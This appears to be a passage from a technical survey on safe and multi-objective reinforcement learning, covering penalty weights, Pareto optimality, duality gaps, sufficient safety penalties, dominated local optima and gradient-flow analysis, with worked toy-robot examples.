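Both scores rise with x, so none of these policies dominates another and all of them are Pareto-optimal in this class. But L_λ = 8 + (0.4 − 4λ)x + 1.6x² curves upward in x, so its maximum is always at x = 0 or x = 1, and a weight can select only the two ends of the front. At λ = 0.5, for example, the penalized objective is 8 at both ends and 7.6 at x = 0.5. One bit of memory improves the middle of the front. A robot that flips a coin at the door and remembers the result can score (9, 2), while the memoryless robot at x = 0.5 scores (8.6, 2).

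### Why a sweep of weights jumps

Even when every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal at some weight, a designer who tries a range of weights will find very few of them. In the two-state environment, perfect training produces a policy with a task return of 12.5 and a safety score of 2 at λ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and one with a task return of 6.5 and a safety score of 8 at λ = 1.1, 2 and 4. As λ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the task return falls by almost half and the safety score quadruples.

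The front between these two corners is a straight line, along which giving up one unit of task return gains one unit of safety. At λ = 0.99, the corner at (12.5, 2) has a penalized objective of 14.48, the policy at (10, 4.5) has 14.455, and the corner at (6.5, 8) has 14.42. At λ = 1.01 the order reverses. The middle policy is optimal only at exactly λ = 1, where every policy on the line has the same objective. Lu and colleagues add that a designer does not know such weights in advance, that a tiny error in the weight makes a corner optimal again, and that most algorithms favour deterministic policies.

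A jump in a sweep is therefore no evidence that training failed. A cost that *rises* with the weight is evidence of failure, apart from measurement noise. Let A be a maximum at weight λ and B a maximum at a larger weight λ′. Then L_λ(A) ≥ L_λ(B) and L_λ′(B) ≥ L_λ′(A). Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives

(λ′ − λ)(J_C(A) − J_C(B)) ≥ 0

so B's safety cost is no higher than A's. The same reasoning shows that its task return is no higher either. A sweep may stand still and then leap, but with perfect training it never turns back. The workshop designer who went from Fast at λ = 0 to Stay at λ = 5 cannot excuse the result as a jump between corners, because Stay is not a corner of the front. Perfect training would have leapt from Fast to Careful at λ = 0.5 and remained there.

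Lu and colleagues smooth out the jumps by rewarding the agent at each step for randomness. The reward is α times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over the actions. In the two-state environment, adding such a bonus to L_λ with α = 0.5 makes the probability of a₀ in s₀ rise from 2% at λ = 0.5 to 50% at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 1.5. Setting λ to about 0.96 gives almost exactly (10, 4.5).

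The bonus also makes the agent randomize where randomizing doesn't help. With α = 2 and λ = 1, the best policy takes the wrong action in s₁ 12% of the time and scores (9.20, 5.06). A policy on the edge scores (9.3, 5.2) and dominates it. Perfect training can thus return a dominated policy if its objective includes a term besides L_λ. Lu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a simulated hopping robot with α at 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8. Learning became faster and steadier as α rose, but final performance fell at 0.8.

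### Cost limits and the duality gap

A designer who wants a point between the corners can set a cost limit instead of a penalty weight. With a limit of d = 1 in the workshop, the best policy always enters, and it acts carefully three times out of four. Its task return is 8.5 and its safety cost is 1.

For each weight, let

D(λ) = max over π of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

A policy within the limit has J_C − d ≤ 0, so the penalty term never lowers its return. D(λ) is therefore at least the best return that the limit allows. The lowest value of D over all λ ≥ 0 is the tightest of these upper bounds, and the difference between it and that best return is the *duality gap*.

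Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero when rewards and costs are bounded, the totals are discounted, the agent may use any stochastic policy, and at least one policy keeps within the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). In the workshop, D(λ) is 10 − 3λ up to λ = 0.5 and 8 + λ beyond it. Its lowest value, 8.5, equals the best return within the limit, so the gap is zero.

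The proof again uses occupancy measures. Let P(d) be the highest task return achievable under a limit of d. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy that stays within the average of the limits and earns the average of the returns, so P at the average limit is at least that high. P is therefore concave, and at each d a straight line touches its graph from above. The slope of that line is the optimal weight λ*, the extra task return the designer gains per unit she loosens the limit. In the workshop, P(d) = 8 + 0.5d up to d = 4, so the slope is 0.5.

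The theorem does not hold if the robot must follow a deterministic policy. Careful is then the best policy within the limit, with a return of 8, but the lowest value of D is still 8.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5.

Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, it can match that policy's occupancy measure to within ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in each state can grow to 0.1 overall. The bound applies to what a network can represent, not to whether gradient steps will find the right parameters.

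Even the right weight does not guarantee the right policy. At λ = 0.5, every workshop policy that always enters has a penalized objective of 8, including Fast, whose safety cost is four times the limit.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues base their objection on ties like this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their example, an agent moves among three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it may stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁, at least a third in R₂, and as much as possible of the rest in R₀. Choosing each move by a fair coin flip solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

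If we turn the two requirements into weights λ₁ and λ₂, a step in R₀ gives a reward of 1, a step in R₁ gives λ₁ and a step in R₂ gives λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R₀, which leaves too little for the other two. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays permanently in the place with that weight. The coin-flipping policy is a maximum only when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but then every step gives the same reward, so *every* policy is a maximum and the weights cannot single out the coin-flipping one.

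Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the best policies within the limits always maximize the penalized reward at the optimal weights, but other policies may maximize it too. They expect such ties to be common. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy maximizes the penalized reward, while the best policy within a limit often has to randomize. When it does, it ties with a deterministic policy at the optimal weights.

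This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' claim that weighted sums are no bottleneck, because the two groups mean different things by finding a policy. Lu and colleagues prove that each Pareto-optimal policy is *a* maximum at some weight, whereas Calvo-Fullana and colleagues want it to be the *only* maximum, so that any training program that finds a maximum finds that policy. A designer needs the policy to be the only maximum, which happens only at corners. A tie at a positive weight can make her miss her cost limit, but it cannot give her a dominated policy, because every maximum at that weight is undominated.

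The paper proposes adjusting the weights even after training. The agent learns a good policy for every combination of weights and, while running, raises the weight of any requirement it has been failing to meet. In the three-place example, it switches among deterministic policies so that its time in each place averages out correctly, although none of these policies meets the requirements by itself. Under the paper's assumptions, the requirements hold in the long run with probability 1, and the average task reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size of the weights and B bounds how far any single reward can be from its requirement. With η = 0.01 and B = 1, the shortfall in task reward is at most 0.005 per step on average.

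### Tchebycheff scalarization

Another way to reach the policies between corners is to replace the weighted sum with a different formula. Tchebycheff scalarization starts from an ideal point, made up of the best achievable value of each score taken separately. It then selects the policy whose *largest* weighted shortfall from that point is smallest:

minimize over π: max( w_R (z_R − J_R(π)), w_C (J_C(π) − z_C) )

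Here z_R is the highest achievable task return, z_C is the lowest achievable safety cost, and w_R and w_C are positive weights.

In the two-state environment, the ideal point has a task return of 12.5 and a safety score of 8.5. The deterministic policy at (10, 2.5) falls short of it by 2.5 and 6. With w_R = 2 and w_C = 1, these shortfalls become 5 and 6, so the largest weighted shortfall is 6. The corresponding values for the others are 6.5 for (12.5, 2), 12 for (6.5, 8) and 17 for (4, 8.5). The formula selects (10, 2.5) because its value is the smallest, although no penalty weight could select that policy. Lu and colleagues cite Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) for this advantage and observe that it disappears for stochastic policies, where weighted sums miss no part of the Pareto front.

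Stochastic policies still have one benefit, which is that they give a unique best score pair between the corners. With the same weights, the best stochastic policy scores about (10.33, 4.17), where both weighted shortfalls equal 4.33. A small change in the weights moves this point only slightly along the edge.

This objective is difficult to train on because the larger of two expected totals is not an expected total of per-step rewards, so the designer cannot get it by changing the line that computes the reward. One workaround is to search for the fixed weighting of the two shortfalls under which the agent does worst. For a convex set of scores, this gives the same optimal value, but in the example the search ends at the weighting that corresponds to λ = 1, where every point on the edge ties again.

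The formula can also select a dominated policy. With equal weights and deterministic policies in the workshop, Careful's largest shortfall from the ideal (10, 0) is 2. A policy that scored (8, 1) would have the same largest shortfall, so the two would tie even though Careful dominates it. Designers can avoid this by breaking ties in favour of the better weighted sum.

### How large a penalty must be

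Many designers want no failures at all, rather than a point in the middle of the front, and ask how large the penalty must be to rule failures out. On a front made of straight edges, any weight above the exchange rate on the last edge before the safe end is enough. That rate is 0.5 in the workshop and 5 in the two-state environment. Designers rarely know this rate, so several papers derive a sufficient penalty from quantities that are easier to estimate.

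No policy can stay strictly below a limit of zero, so Slater's condition fails and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not apply. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, treat this case for deterministic systems. They distinguish failure from the point of no return. A robot that has driven off a ledge has not yet hit the ground, but it can no longer avoid doing so. They prove that if the time from any such point to failure has an upper bound T_f, there is a finite penalty p* above which all optimal policies avoid failure wherever it is avoidable and earn as much as any policy that does so.

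The threshold grows with the reward available on the way to failure and shrinks as the worst safe state becomes more valuable. It also grows exponentially with T_f, because discounting weakens the penalty before it reaches the moment of decision. Massiani and colleagues work this out for a robot on a shelf of length L, which drives at speed v. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. If a reward t units of time away counts for e^(−t/τ), then

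p* = τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ))) e^(T_f/τ) − τ

With τ = 1, L = 1 and v = 0.2, a fall that lasts 1 unit of time requires a penalty above 4.4, and a fall that lasts 3 units requires one above 39.

The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. For a simulated satellite that must hold its orbit, Massiani and colleagues found that any positive penalty was enough when the reward was 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere. When they gave the same reward for being near the target height at any speed, the satellite could receive it even when failure was already unavoidable, and the penalty had to be 111.

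Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler bound. Their example is a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop, even if it brakes at once. Suppose that the environment is deterministic, that each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that failure follows at most H steps after it becomes unavoidable. From the moment of failure the agent pays C at every step, forever. An unsafe action then earns at most r_max for H steps and −C after that, while a safe action can always lead to at least r_min per step. Safe actions are therefore better whenever

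(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, γ^H is 0.904 for H = 10, so C must exceed 0.106. For H = 100, γ^H is 0.366 and C must exceed 1.73. The agent receives this penalty at every step forever after failure, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure, or about 10.6 and 173 respectively. A tenfold increase in the horizon thus raises the sufficient penalty about sixteenfold. Thomas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and looked ahead 10 steps in all their robot experiments, and their program recomputed C from the lowest and highest rewards observed so far.

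When the environment involves chance, no policy may be able to rule out failure, and the natural aim is to make it as unlikely as possible. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks without discounting that end in either a goal or an unsafe state. Their sufficient penalty is

(r_max − r_min) · D/κ

or −r_min if that is larger. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability κ is the smallest difference that a choice between two policies makes to the chance of ending safely. (It has to range over policies that differ in safety, since two equally safe routes would otherwise make it 0.) If the agent's choices shift that chance by only 0.2, the penalty must be five times as large as in an environment where they decide the outcome completely.

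In the simplest example, each step carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state carries only the same penalty of 1, the agent will go straight there to end the episode sooner. The formula gives a penalty of 2 for entering it, which makes the two routes equally good.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task reward. If the agent receives a reward of 100 for the step into the goal, the formula gives a penalty of 202, but a penalty of 1 is enough, because the safe route then returns 99 and the unsafe one returns −1. Like the bound of Thomas and colleagues, the formula is best read as giving a sufficient penalty that may be far larger than necessary.

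In theory, a larger penalty is harmless only if the task can be done with complete safety. Suppose Careful had a safety cost of 0.01 instead of 0. Its penalized objective would be 8 − 0.01λ, so Stay would be the best policy above λ = 800. An agent that stood at the door at λ = 1000 would then be behaving optimally under the objective its designer chose. At λ = 5, Careful would still lead Stay by 7.95, and the same behaviour would be a failure of training. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect penalties to harm performance when disturbances make some risk of failure unavoidable, and they suggest limiting the risk instead. But with a non-zero limit, policies can tie again. In a small example of theirs with a permitted risk of 0.01, the best policy maximizes the penalized objective only at a penalty of 10, where every other policy maximizes it too.

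All these thresholds assume an agent that finds the maximum. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration in practice, and they recommend the smallest sufficient one. They also leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the policy. Their proof treats the values of safe and doomed states as independent, but in a network, changing the value of one state can change the values of others.

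## Local optima, stationary points and dominated local optima

Policy-gradient training only takes small steps uphill, so it can stop at a policy that scores higher than all its neighbours even though a distant policy dominates it. In the workshop example, Stay is such a policy at λ = 5.

### Five terms

A *stationary point* of L_λ is a parameter setting from which no small step raises L_λ to first order, that is, in proportion to the step's length. At an interior point, where the parameters can move in every direction, the gradient must be zero, so ∇J_R = λ∇J_C. At an edge such as p = 0, where the parameters can move only one way, the point is stationary if L_λ does not rise to first order in that direction.

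A *Pareto-stationary point* is a parameter setting from which no small step improves both scores to first order. This definition does not involve λ.

A *local optimum* is a policy for which no nearby policy has a higher L_λ. It is a *dominated local optimum* if another policy in the class dominates it. When λ > 0, that other policy cannot be nearby. A *plateau* is a region where training is very slow but a small step can still increase L_λ, so it is not a local optimum.

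In the workshop at λ = 5, the penalized objective is L₅ = p(18q − 10), where p is the probability that the robot enters and q is the probability that it acts carefully once inside. The terms apply to seven of the robot's policies as follows.

| Policy | p | q | Stationary for L₅ | Pareto-stationary | Local optimum of L₅ | Dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, usually fast if inside | 0 | 0.2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
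| Stay, borderline | 0 | 5/9 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Stay, usually careful if inside | 0 | 0.9 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Enter half the time, always careful | 0.5 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | no | no | yes |
| Fast | 1 | 0 | no | yes | no | no |
| Careful | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first policy is a dominated local optimum. Entering slightly more often lowers L₅, because the robot would usually be fast inside. Changing q alone has no effect, because the robot never enters. The borderline policy is stationary, but it is not a local optimum, because raising both p and q by 0.1 increases L₅ from 0 to 0.18. All three versions of Stay behave identically, so they have the same scores. They differ only in what the robot would do if it entered the room, which determines whether training can improve them.

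### Stationary points can be dominated

Every stationary point of L_λ = J_R − λJ_C with λ ≥ 0 is Pareto-stationary. If a small step from such a point raised J_R and lowered J_C to first order, it would also raise L_λ to first order, so the point would not be stationary.

The converse nearly holds at interior points. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that no direction improves every objective exactly when some weighted average of their gradients is zero. For our two scores, this means that there are non-negative weights w_R and w_C, adding up to 1, with

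w_R ∇J_R − w_C ∇J_C = 0

If w_R is positive, dividing by it gives ∇J_R = λ∇J_C with λ = w_C/w_R, so the point is stationary for that penalty weight. If w_R is 0, the gradient of the safety cost must be zero.

A Pareto-stationary point can be Pareto-optimal. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) illustrates Pareto stationarity with two losses to be minimized, θ²/2 and (θ − 1)²/2. At θ = 1/2 their slopes are 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, although neither loss is at its minimum. This point is also Pareto-optimal, since moving either way makes one loss worse.

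Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, and *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives the conditions under which the reverse is true. If all the losses are convex, a Pareto-stationary point is weakly Pareto-optimal, and if they are strictly convex, it is Pareto-optimal. For scores to be maximized, "concave" replaces "convex". The expected return of a neural-network policy is rarely concave in the network's parameters, and even L₅ in the workshop is not concave in p and q.

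Without such a condition, a Pareto-stationary point can be dominated. *GaussianPSL* (2025), a paper on methods that learn a whole Pareto front at once, states that the dominating solution may be far away in parameter space. Two learned solutions can both be Pareto-stationary even though one dominates the other.

### When dominated local optima cannot exist

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a policy cannot be a dominated local optimum at any positive λ if it visits every state and the agent can choose action probabilities freely and separately in each state.

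Suppose that policy A meets these conditions and B dominates it. Let x_A and x_B be their occupancy measures, the discounted frequencies of each state-action pair. For any small ε > 0, the mixture

x_ε = (1 − ε)x_A + εx_B

is the occupancy measure of some policy A_ε. Both scores are linear in the occupancy measure. If g is B's reward gap over A and h its cost gap, then

J_R(A_ε) = J_R(A) + εg

J_C(A_ε) = J_C(A) − εh

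Neither gap is negative and at least one is positive, so A_ε dominates A however small ε is. A_ε exceeds A on the penalized objective by ε(g + λh), which is positive when λ > 0.

We still need to show that A_ε is near A. Write x(s) for the total frequency of visits to state s. In that state, A_ε averages the two policies' action probabilities, giving B's the weight

εx_B(s) / ((1 − ε)x_A(s) + εx_B(s))

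Since x_A(s) is positive, this weight goes to 0 as ε does. A therefore has neighbours with a higher L_λ and is not a local optimum. The same proof works for any B with a higher penalized objective, whether or not B dominates A. So under these two conditions, every local optimum is global.

The robot that flips a coin at both points scores (4.5, 1). Mixing 10% of Careful's visits into its own gives a policy with p = 0.55 and q ≈ 0.59, which scores (4.85, 0.9) and is better on both measures. At λ = 5, the penalized objective rises from −0.5 to 0.35.

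Lu and colleagues prove a related result by a different route. If a policy is not optimal for any weighted sum of the scores, including sums with negative weights, then policies arbitrarily close to it can move the scores in any direction. Negative weights must be included because, for example, a policy with the lowest possible task return has no neighbours with a lower one. In the proof, they find a state where a different action would help and multiply the gain there by a factor that is positive only if the current policy reaches that state. The proof therefore also requires the policy to reach that state, although the proposition does not list this as a condition.

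Improving both scores may require changing the policy in several states at once, whereas with a single score a change in one state is always enough. In the two-state environment of Lu and colleagues, the policy called Even chooses each action with probability 0.5 and earns (8.25, 5.25) from s₀, where higher is better on both scores. Raising the probability of the first action by 0.02 in s₀ changes the scores by −0.12 and +0.12. Raising it by 0.1 in s₁ changes them by +0.25 and −0.05. Each change alone is a trade-off, but together they give (8.38, 5.32). Checking one state at a time would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that Even could not be improved.

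### States the agent never visits

If the robot never enters the workshop, x_A is 0 inside it, so the weight on Careful's action probabilities there is 1 for every positive ε. Mixing in even a millionth of Careful's visits therefore changes q to 1. A dominating policy still exists for every positive ε, but it is not a neighbour of a policy with q = 0.2.

For a general penalty weight, the objective in the workshop is

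L_λ = p(10 − 4λ + q(4λ − 2))

When λ is above 2.5, every policy with p = 0 and q below (4λ − 10)/(4λ − 2) is a local optimum. At λ = 5, this bound is 5/9 and the slope in q is 18p, which is 0 when p = 0. The robot could therefore raise q while keeping p at 0 without losing anything, but the gradient does not move it in that direction.

Rare visits cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the robot enters in 1% of episodes and acts carefully in 10% of those. Mixing in 1% of Careful's visits raises p, the probability of entering, from 0.01 to 0.02, and q, the probability of acting carefully once inside, from 0.1 to 0.55. The small improvement in the proof therefore requires a large change in how the robot acts inside.

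A softmax policy can never reach p = 0, so the proof applies to it, and the robot is not at a local optimum however rarely it enters. It can, however, be on a plateau. If softmax inputs u and v set p and q respectively, the slopes of L₅ are

∂L₅/∂u = p(1 − p)(18q − 10)

∂L₅/∂v = 18p q(1 − q)

Both slopes contain the factor p. At q = 0.3, they are −1.15 and 1.89 when p = 0.5, but only −0.0046 and 0.0038 when p = 0.001. The second slope still points towards more careful behaviour, so moving in that direction increases the objective, but training may not move far enough in the time available.

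### Parameters shared between decisions

The other condition fails when one parameter controls several decisions. Suppose an agent makes two decisions that it cannot tell apart, and at each it takes action a with probability p and action b otherwise. Two a's give a reward of 8 and no cost. Two b's give a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. A mismatch gives nothing. Then

J_R = 8p² + 3(1 − p)²

J_C = (1 − p)²

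L_λ = 8p² + (3 − λ)(1 − p)²

The policy that always takes a scores (8, 0) and strictly dominates the one that always takes b, which scores (3, 1). At p = 0 the slope of L_λ is 2(λ − 3). If λ is below 3, the slope is negative, so taking a slightly more often lowers the penalized objective, and always taking b is a dominated local optimum. The agent loses more from mismatches than it gains from the very rare pairs of a's. If λ is 3 or more, L_λ rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1 and the trap is gone. (At exactly 3 the slope at p = 0 is zero, but L_λ = 8p² still rises.)

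For λ below 3, L_λ also has an interior stationary point, a minimum at p = (3 − λ)/(11 − λ). Small uphill steps lead to p = 0 from starting points below it and to p = 1 from those above it. At λ = 1 the minimum lies at p = 0.2 and scores (2.24, 0.64), so it is Pareto-stationary but badly dominated.

Giving the agent a clock to tell the first decision from the second does not remove the trap. If both probabilities of taking a are 0, raising either or both slightly still adds mostly mismatches. The agent needs to remember its first action, so that it can choose a more often after an a. This raises the chance of earning 8 without affecting what happens after a b. Memory helps as long as the first action is sometimes a. If it never is, the agent again has a state that it does not visit.

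Neural networks share parameters even between states that the agent can tell apart, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another. The proof above therefore does not apply directly to most trained agents, and it leaves open whether they are in traps.

The penalty weight has opposite effects in the two examples.

| λ | Workshop: staying outside is a local optimum for | Two decisions: training falls to p = 0 from |
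|---|---|---|
| 0 | no q | p below 0.27 |
| 1 | no q | p below 0.20 |
| 2 | no q | p below 0.11 |
| 3 | q below 0.20 | no positive p |
| 5 | q below 0.56 | no positive p |
| 10 | q below 0.79 | no positive p |

Whether a larger λ helps a policy leave a local optimum depends on how the cost changes along the way. Along a direction v, the slope of L_λ is v·∇J_R − λ v·∇J_C. In the workshop, a robot that starts to enter more often incurs more cost at first, so a larger λ lowers the slope in that direction. In the other example, moving away from the local optimum reduces the cost, so a larger λ raises the slope. A designer who suspects a dominated local optimum therefore needs to know the costs of nearby policies to decide whether to raise or lower λ.

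### Multiple-gradient descent

Some methods avoid a fixed penalty weight by looking for a step that improves every score. The best known is multiple-gradient descent, which Désidéri introduced in 2012. At each step, the algorithm computes the direction that improves each score fastest, here ∇J_R for the task return and −∇J_C for the safety cost. It then finds the shortest weighted average of these directions, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. If this average is not zero, the algorithm moves along it, which improves both scores to first order. If it is zero, the point is Pareto-stationary and the algorithm stops.

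For the coin-flipping robot, the two directions in (p, q) are (9, −1) for reward and (−2, 2) for cost. Their shortest weighted average puts a weight of about 0.22 on the first and 0.78 on the second, which gives (0.37, 1.35). A step of 0.1 along it changes the robot's (reward, cost) from (4.5, 1) to about (4.69, 0.78). The weight on cost is about 3.6 times the weight on reward, so a penalty weight of 3.6 would give the same direction here, but the algorithm recomputes this ratio at every step.

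Multiple-gradient descent avoids steps that improve one score by worsening the other, but escaping from a dominated policy sometimes requires such a step. In the example with two indistinguishable decisions, an agent at p = 0.25 has a return of about 2.19 and a cost of about 0.56. Taking action a more often would lower its cost but also, at first, its return. Multiple-gradient descent therefore stops there, as it does at every p up to 3/11. Training with λ = 1 reaches (8, 0) from the same point, because the penalized objective allows a temporary loss of return in exchange for safety.

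*Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (2021) defines a *local* Pareto optimum as a point that is Pareto-optimal among its neighbours. According to the paper, multiple-gradient descent can converge to such a point, but which one it reaches depends on the initialization and is hard to control. Any dominated local optimum at a positive λ is a local Pareto optimum, since a nearby policy that dominated it would also do better on L_λ.

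### What the convergence theorems guarantee

*Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Hairi and colleagues, 2024) combines multiple-gradient descent with an actor-critic method, in which a second learned function, the critic, estimates how good each state is. The algorithm changes the weights on the objectives' gradients gradually, to keep noise in the gradient estimates from accumulating. The goal is ε-Pareto stationarity, meaning that some weighted average of these gradients has a squared length of at most ε. Zhou and colleagues prove that, apart from an error due to the critic, a policy drawn at random from the training run achieves this on average after on the order of ε⁻² log(1/ε) samples. This number does not grow with the number of objectives.

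They do not aim for Pareto optimality because finding a Pareto-optimal solution is NP-hard for non-convex problems in general, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But when there are finitely many states and a separate choice in each, linear programming on the occupancy measures finds a Pareto-optimal policy efficiently.

The guarantee is particularly weak for safety costs. A policy with no safety cost at all is Pareto-stationary whatever its task return, since no step can lower the cost further. A nearly harmless policy comes close. To show this, we can use a standard lemma, which He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, prove in an appendix. Suppose that ∇J_C changes by at most κ times the distance moved in parameter space, an assumption of the kind that Zhou and colleagues also make. By the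 lemma, a step of −∇J_C/κ lowers the cost by at least |∇J_C|²/(2κ). Since the cost cannot fall below 0,

|∇J_C|² ≤ 2κJ_C

Putting all the weight on the cost then shows that every policy with J_C ≤ ε/(2κ) is ε-Pareto-stationary, even if it does almost nothing.

Zhou and colleagues also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state under every policy it can represent. This assumption rules out a robot that never enters the workshop but still allows one that almost never does. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.3, the softmax robot has a task return of 0.009 and a squared cost gradient of about 0.0000085. It is therefore ε-Pareto-stationary at ε = 0.00001, even though Careful has a task return of 8 and zero cost.

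Adapting the weights does not give a stronger guarantee than keeping them fixed. Zhou and colleagues note that their algorithm approaches stationarity at a rate of the same order with fixed weights, which amounts to training with a fixed penalty. They argue that Pareto optimality is hard to guarantee with fixed weights because the algorithm does not explore the Pareto front, but their theorem does not guarantee it with adaptive weights either.

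The experiments give some evidence that adaptive weights help in practice. On logs from the video app Kuaishou, the adaptive version scored better than one with fixed weights on six of seven measures, including clicks, likes and watch time. Its dislike score, where lower is better, was worse (1.486 against 1.428), so neither version dominates the other.

A Pareto-stationary policy can be dominated even when the problem is convex. The robot that enters half the time and is always careful inside scores (4, 0). Its policy is Pareto-stationary, but Careful dominates it. The problem is convex because both scores are linear in the robot's occupancy measure. Zhou and colleagues and *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both state that Pareto-stationary solutions are Pareto-optimal when the problem is convex, which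 is too strong.

Hairi and colleagues' algorithm, MOCHA, combines multiple-gradient descent with Tchebycheff scalarization, so that a designer can vary the weights and collect a range of solutions. If MOCHA solved each scalarized problem exactly, every solution would be at least weakly Pareto-optimal, but its convergence theorem guarantees only near-Pareto stationarity for each set of positive weights. Hairi and colleagues therefore describe their target as the "Pareto stationarity front", which contains the Pareto front but can also contain dominated policies. A designer can discard any result that another result dominates, but this does not reveal policies that none of the runs found.

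For language models, He and Maghsudi propose PAMA, a way of choosing the weights that takes less computation because it avoids comparing gradients with billions of entries. In the abstract, they describe a Pareto-stationary point as one where no objective can improve without making another worse, which is the definition of Pareto optimality. They are more careful in the appendix, where they say that convergence to Pareto-stationary points is the best guarantee available for current gradient-based methods. Their proof also treats the policy as a single number, although a real language model sets a great many probabilities at once. With a single number, the gradients of any two objectives can only point in the same or opposite directions.

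The convergence theorem for the training method in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) also establishes only that no direction improves all objectives to first order, which does not guarantee the Pareto optimality mentioned in the title.

Under stronger assumptions, *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves the stronger result that the value of the objective converges to its optimum. At a positive penalty weight, a policy in a dominated local optimum could not reach that value. To extend the method to a neural network, the paper assumes that the network closely approximates the policy that each exact update would produce. A network stuck near Stay would violate that assumption.

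## How a penalty can stop an agent learning the safe way to do a task

A robot that almost never enters the workshop may have entered half the time when training began. At λ = 5 the penalized objective is p(18q − 10), where p is the probability of entering and q is the probability of acting carefully once inside. Entering therefore gives a negative penalized return on average until q exceeds 5/9, so a robot that is rarely careful at the start learns to enter less often. But it can learn care only from the times it enters, so the less it enters, the longer q takes to exceed 5/9.

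### Exact training at λ = 5

Suppose that softmax inputs u and v again set p and q, and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, which mathematicians call gradient flow. Then u and v change at rates equal to their slopes, p(1 − p)(18q − 10) and 18pq(1 − q). Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. A small change in u changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and likewise for v and q, so

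dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²(18q − 10)

dq/dt = 18p q²(1 − q)²

Dividing the first by the second removes time and gives the path that training takes through the space of policies:

dp/dq = p(1 − p)²(q − 5/9) / (q²(1 − q)²)

Care, q, only ever rises. The chance of entering, p, falls while q is below 5/9 and rises afterwards, so it is lowest when q = 5/9. To find out how low, we move everything with p to one side and integrate both sides by partial fractions:

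ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) = 5/(9q) + 4/(9(1 − q)) − (1/9) ln(q/(1 − q)) + constant

If the agent starts at p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the left side is 2 and the q terms on the right add up to 11.91, so the constant is −9.91. At q = 5/9, the q terms add up to only 1.98, so the left side has fallen to −7.93, which gives p ≈ 0.00013.

The table shows the same calculation for other starting values of q, always with p = 0.5. The last two columns give the time until the robot is careful in 95% of its entries, for λ = 5 and for a weight of 1. These times come from integrating dq/dt along the path.

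| Starting q | Lowest p at λ = 5 | Time to q = 0.95 at λ = 5 | Time to q = 0.95 at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 2.1 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 2.7 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.00013 | 4,700 | 26 |
| 0.02 | 7 in a trillion | 90 billion | 42 |

The term 5/(9q) causes the damage. When the starting q is small, the lowest p is roughly proportional to e^(−5/(9q)), so a modest difference in initial care greatly changes how rarely the robot enters.

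Exact training eventually escapes. The lowest value p reaches is always above 0, and q keeps rising as long as p is above 0. Once q passes 5/9, entering is worthwhile and the robot moves toward Careful. But with a step size of 0.1, training from the start at q = 0.02 would need about 900 billion updates to escape.

### Why a weight of 1 avoids the fall

At λ = 1 the penalized objective is p(6 + 2q). Even a fast entry is worth 6, so p rises from every starting point. The slope towards care is 2pq(1 − q), a ninth of its value at λ = 5 for the same p and q. The robot therefore learns less from each entry, but it makes up for this by entering much more often.

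We assume a step size of 0.1, one episode per update, and a starting q of 0.05. At λ = 5, exact training raises q to 5/9 after an expected 14 or so entries, spread over about 23,000 episodes. At λ = 1, reaching 5/9 takes about 130 entries, which the robot makes in about 140 episodes.

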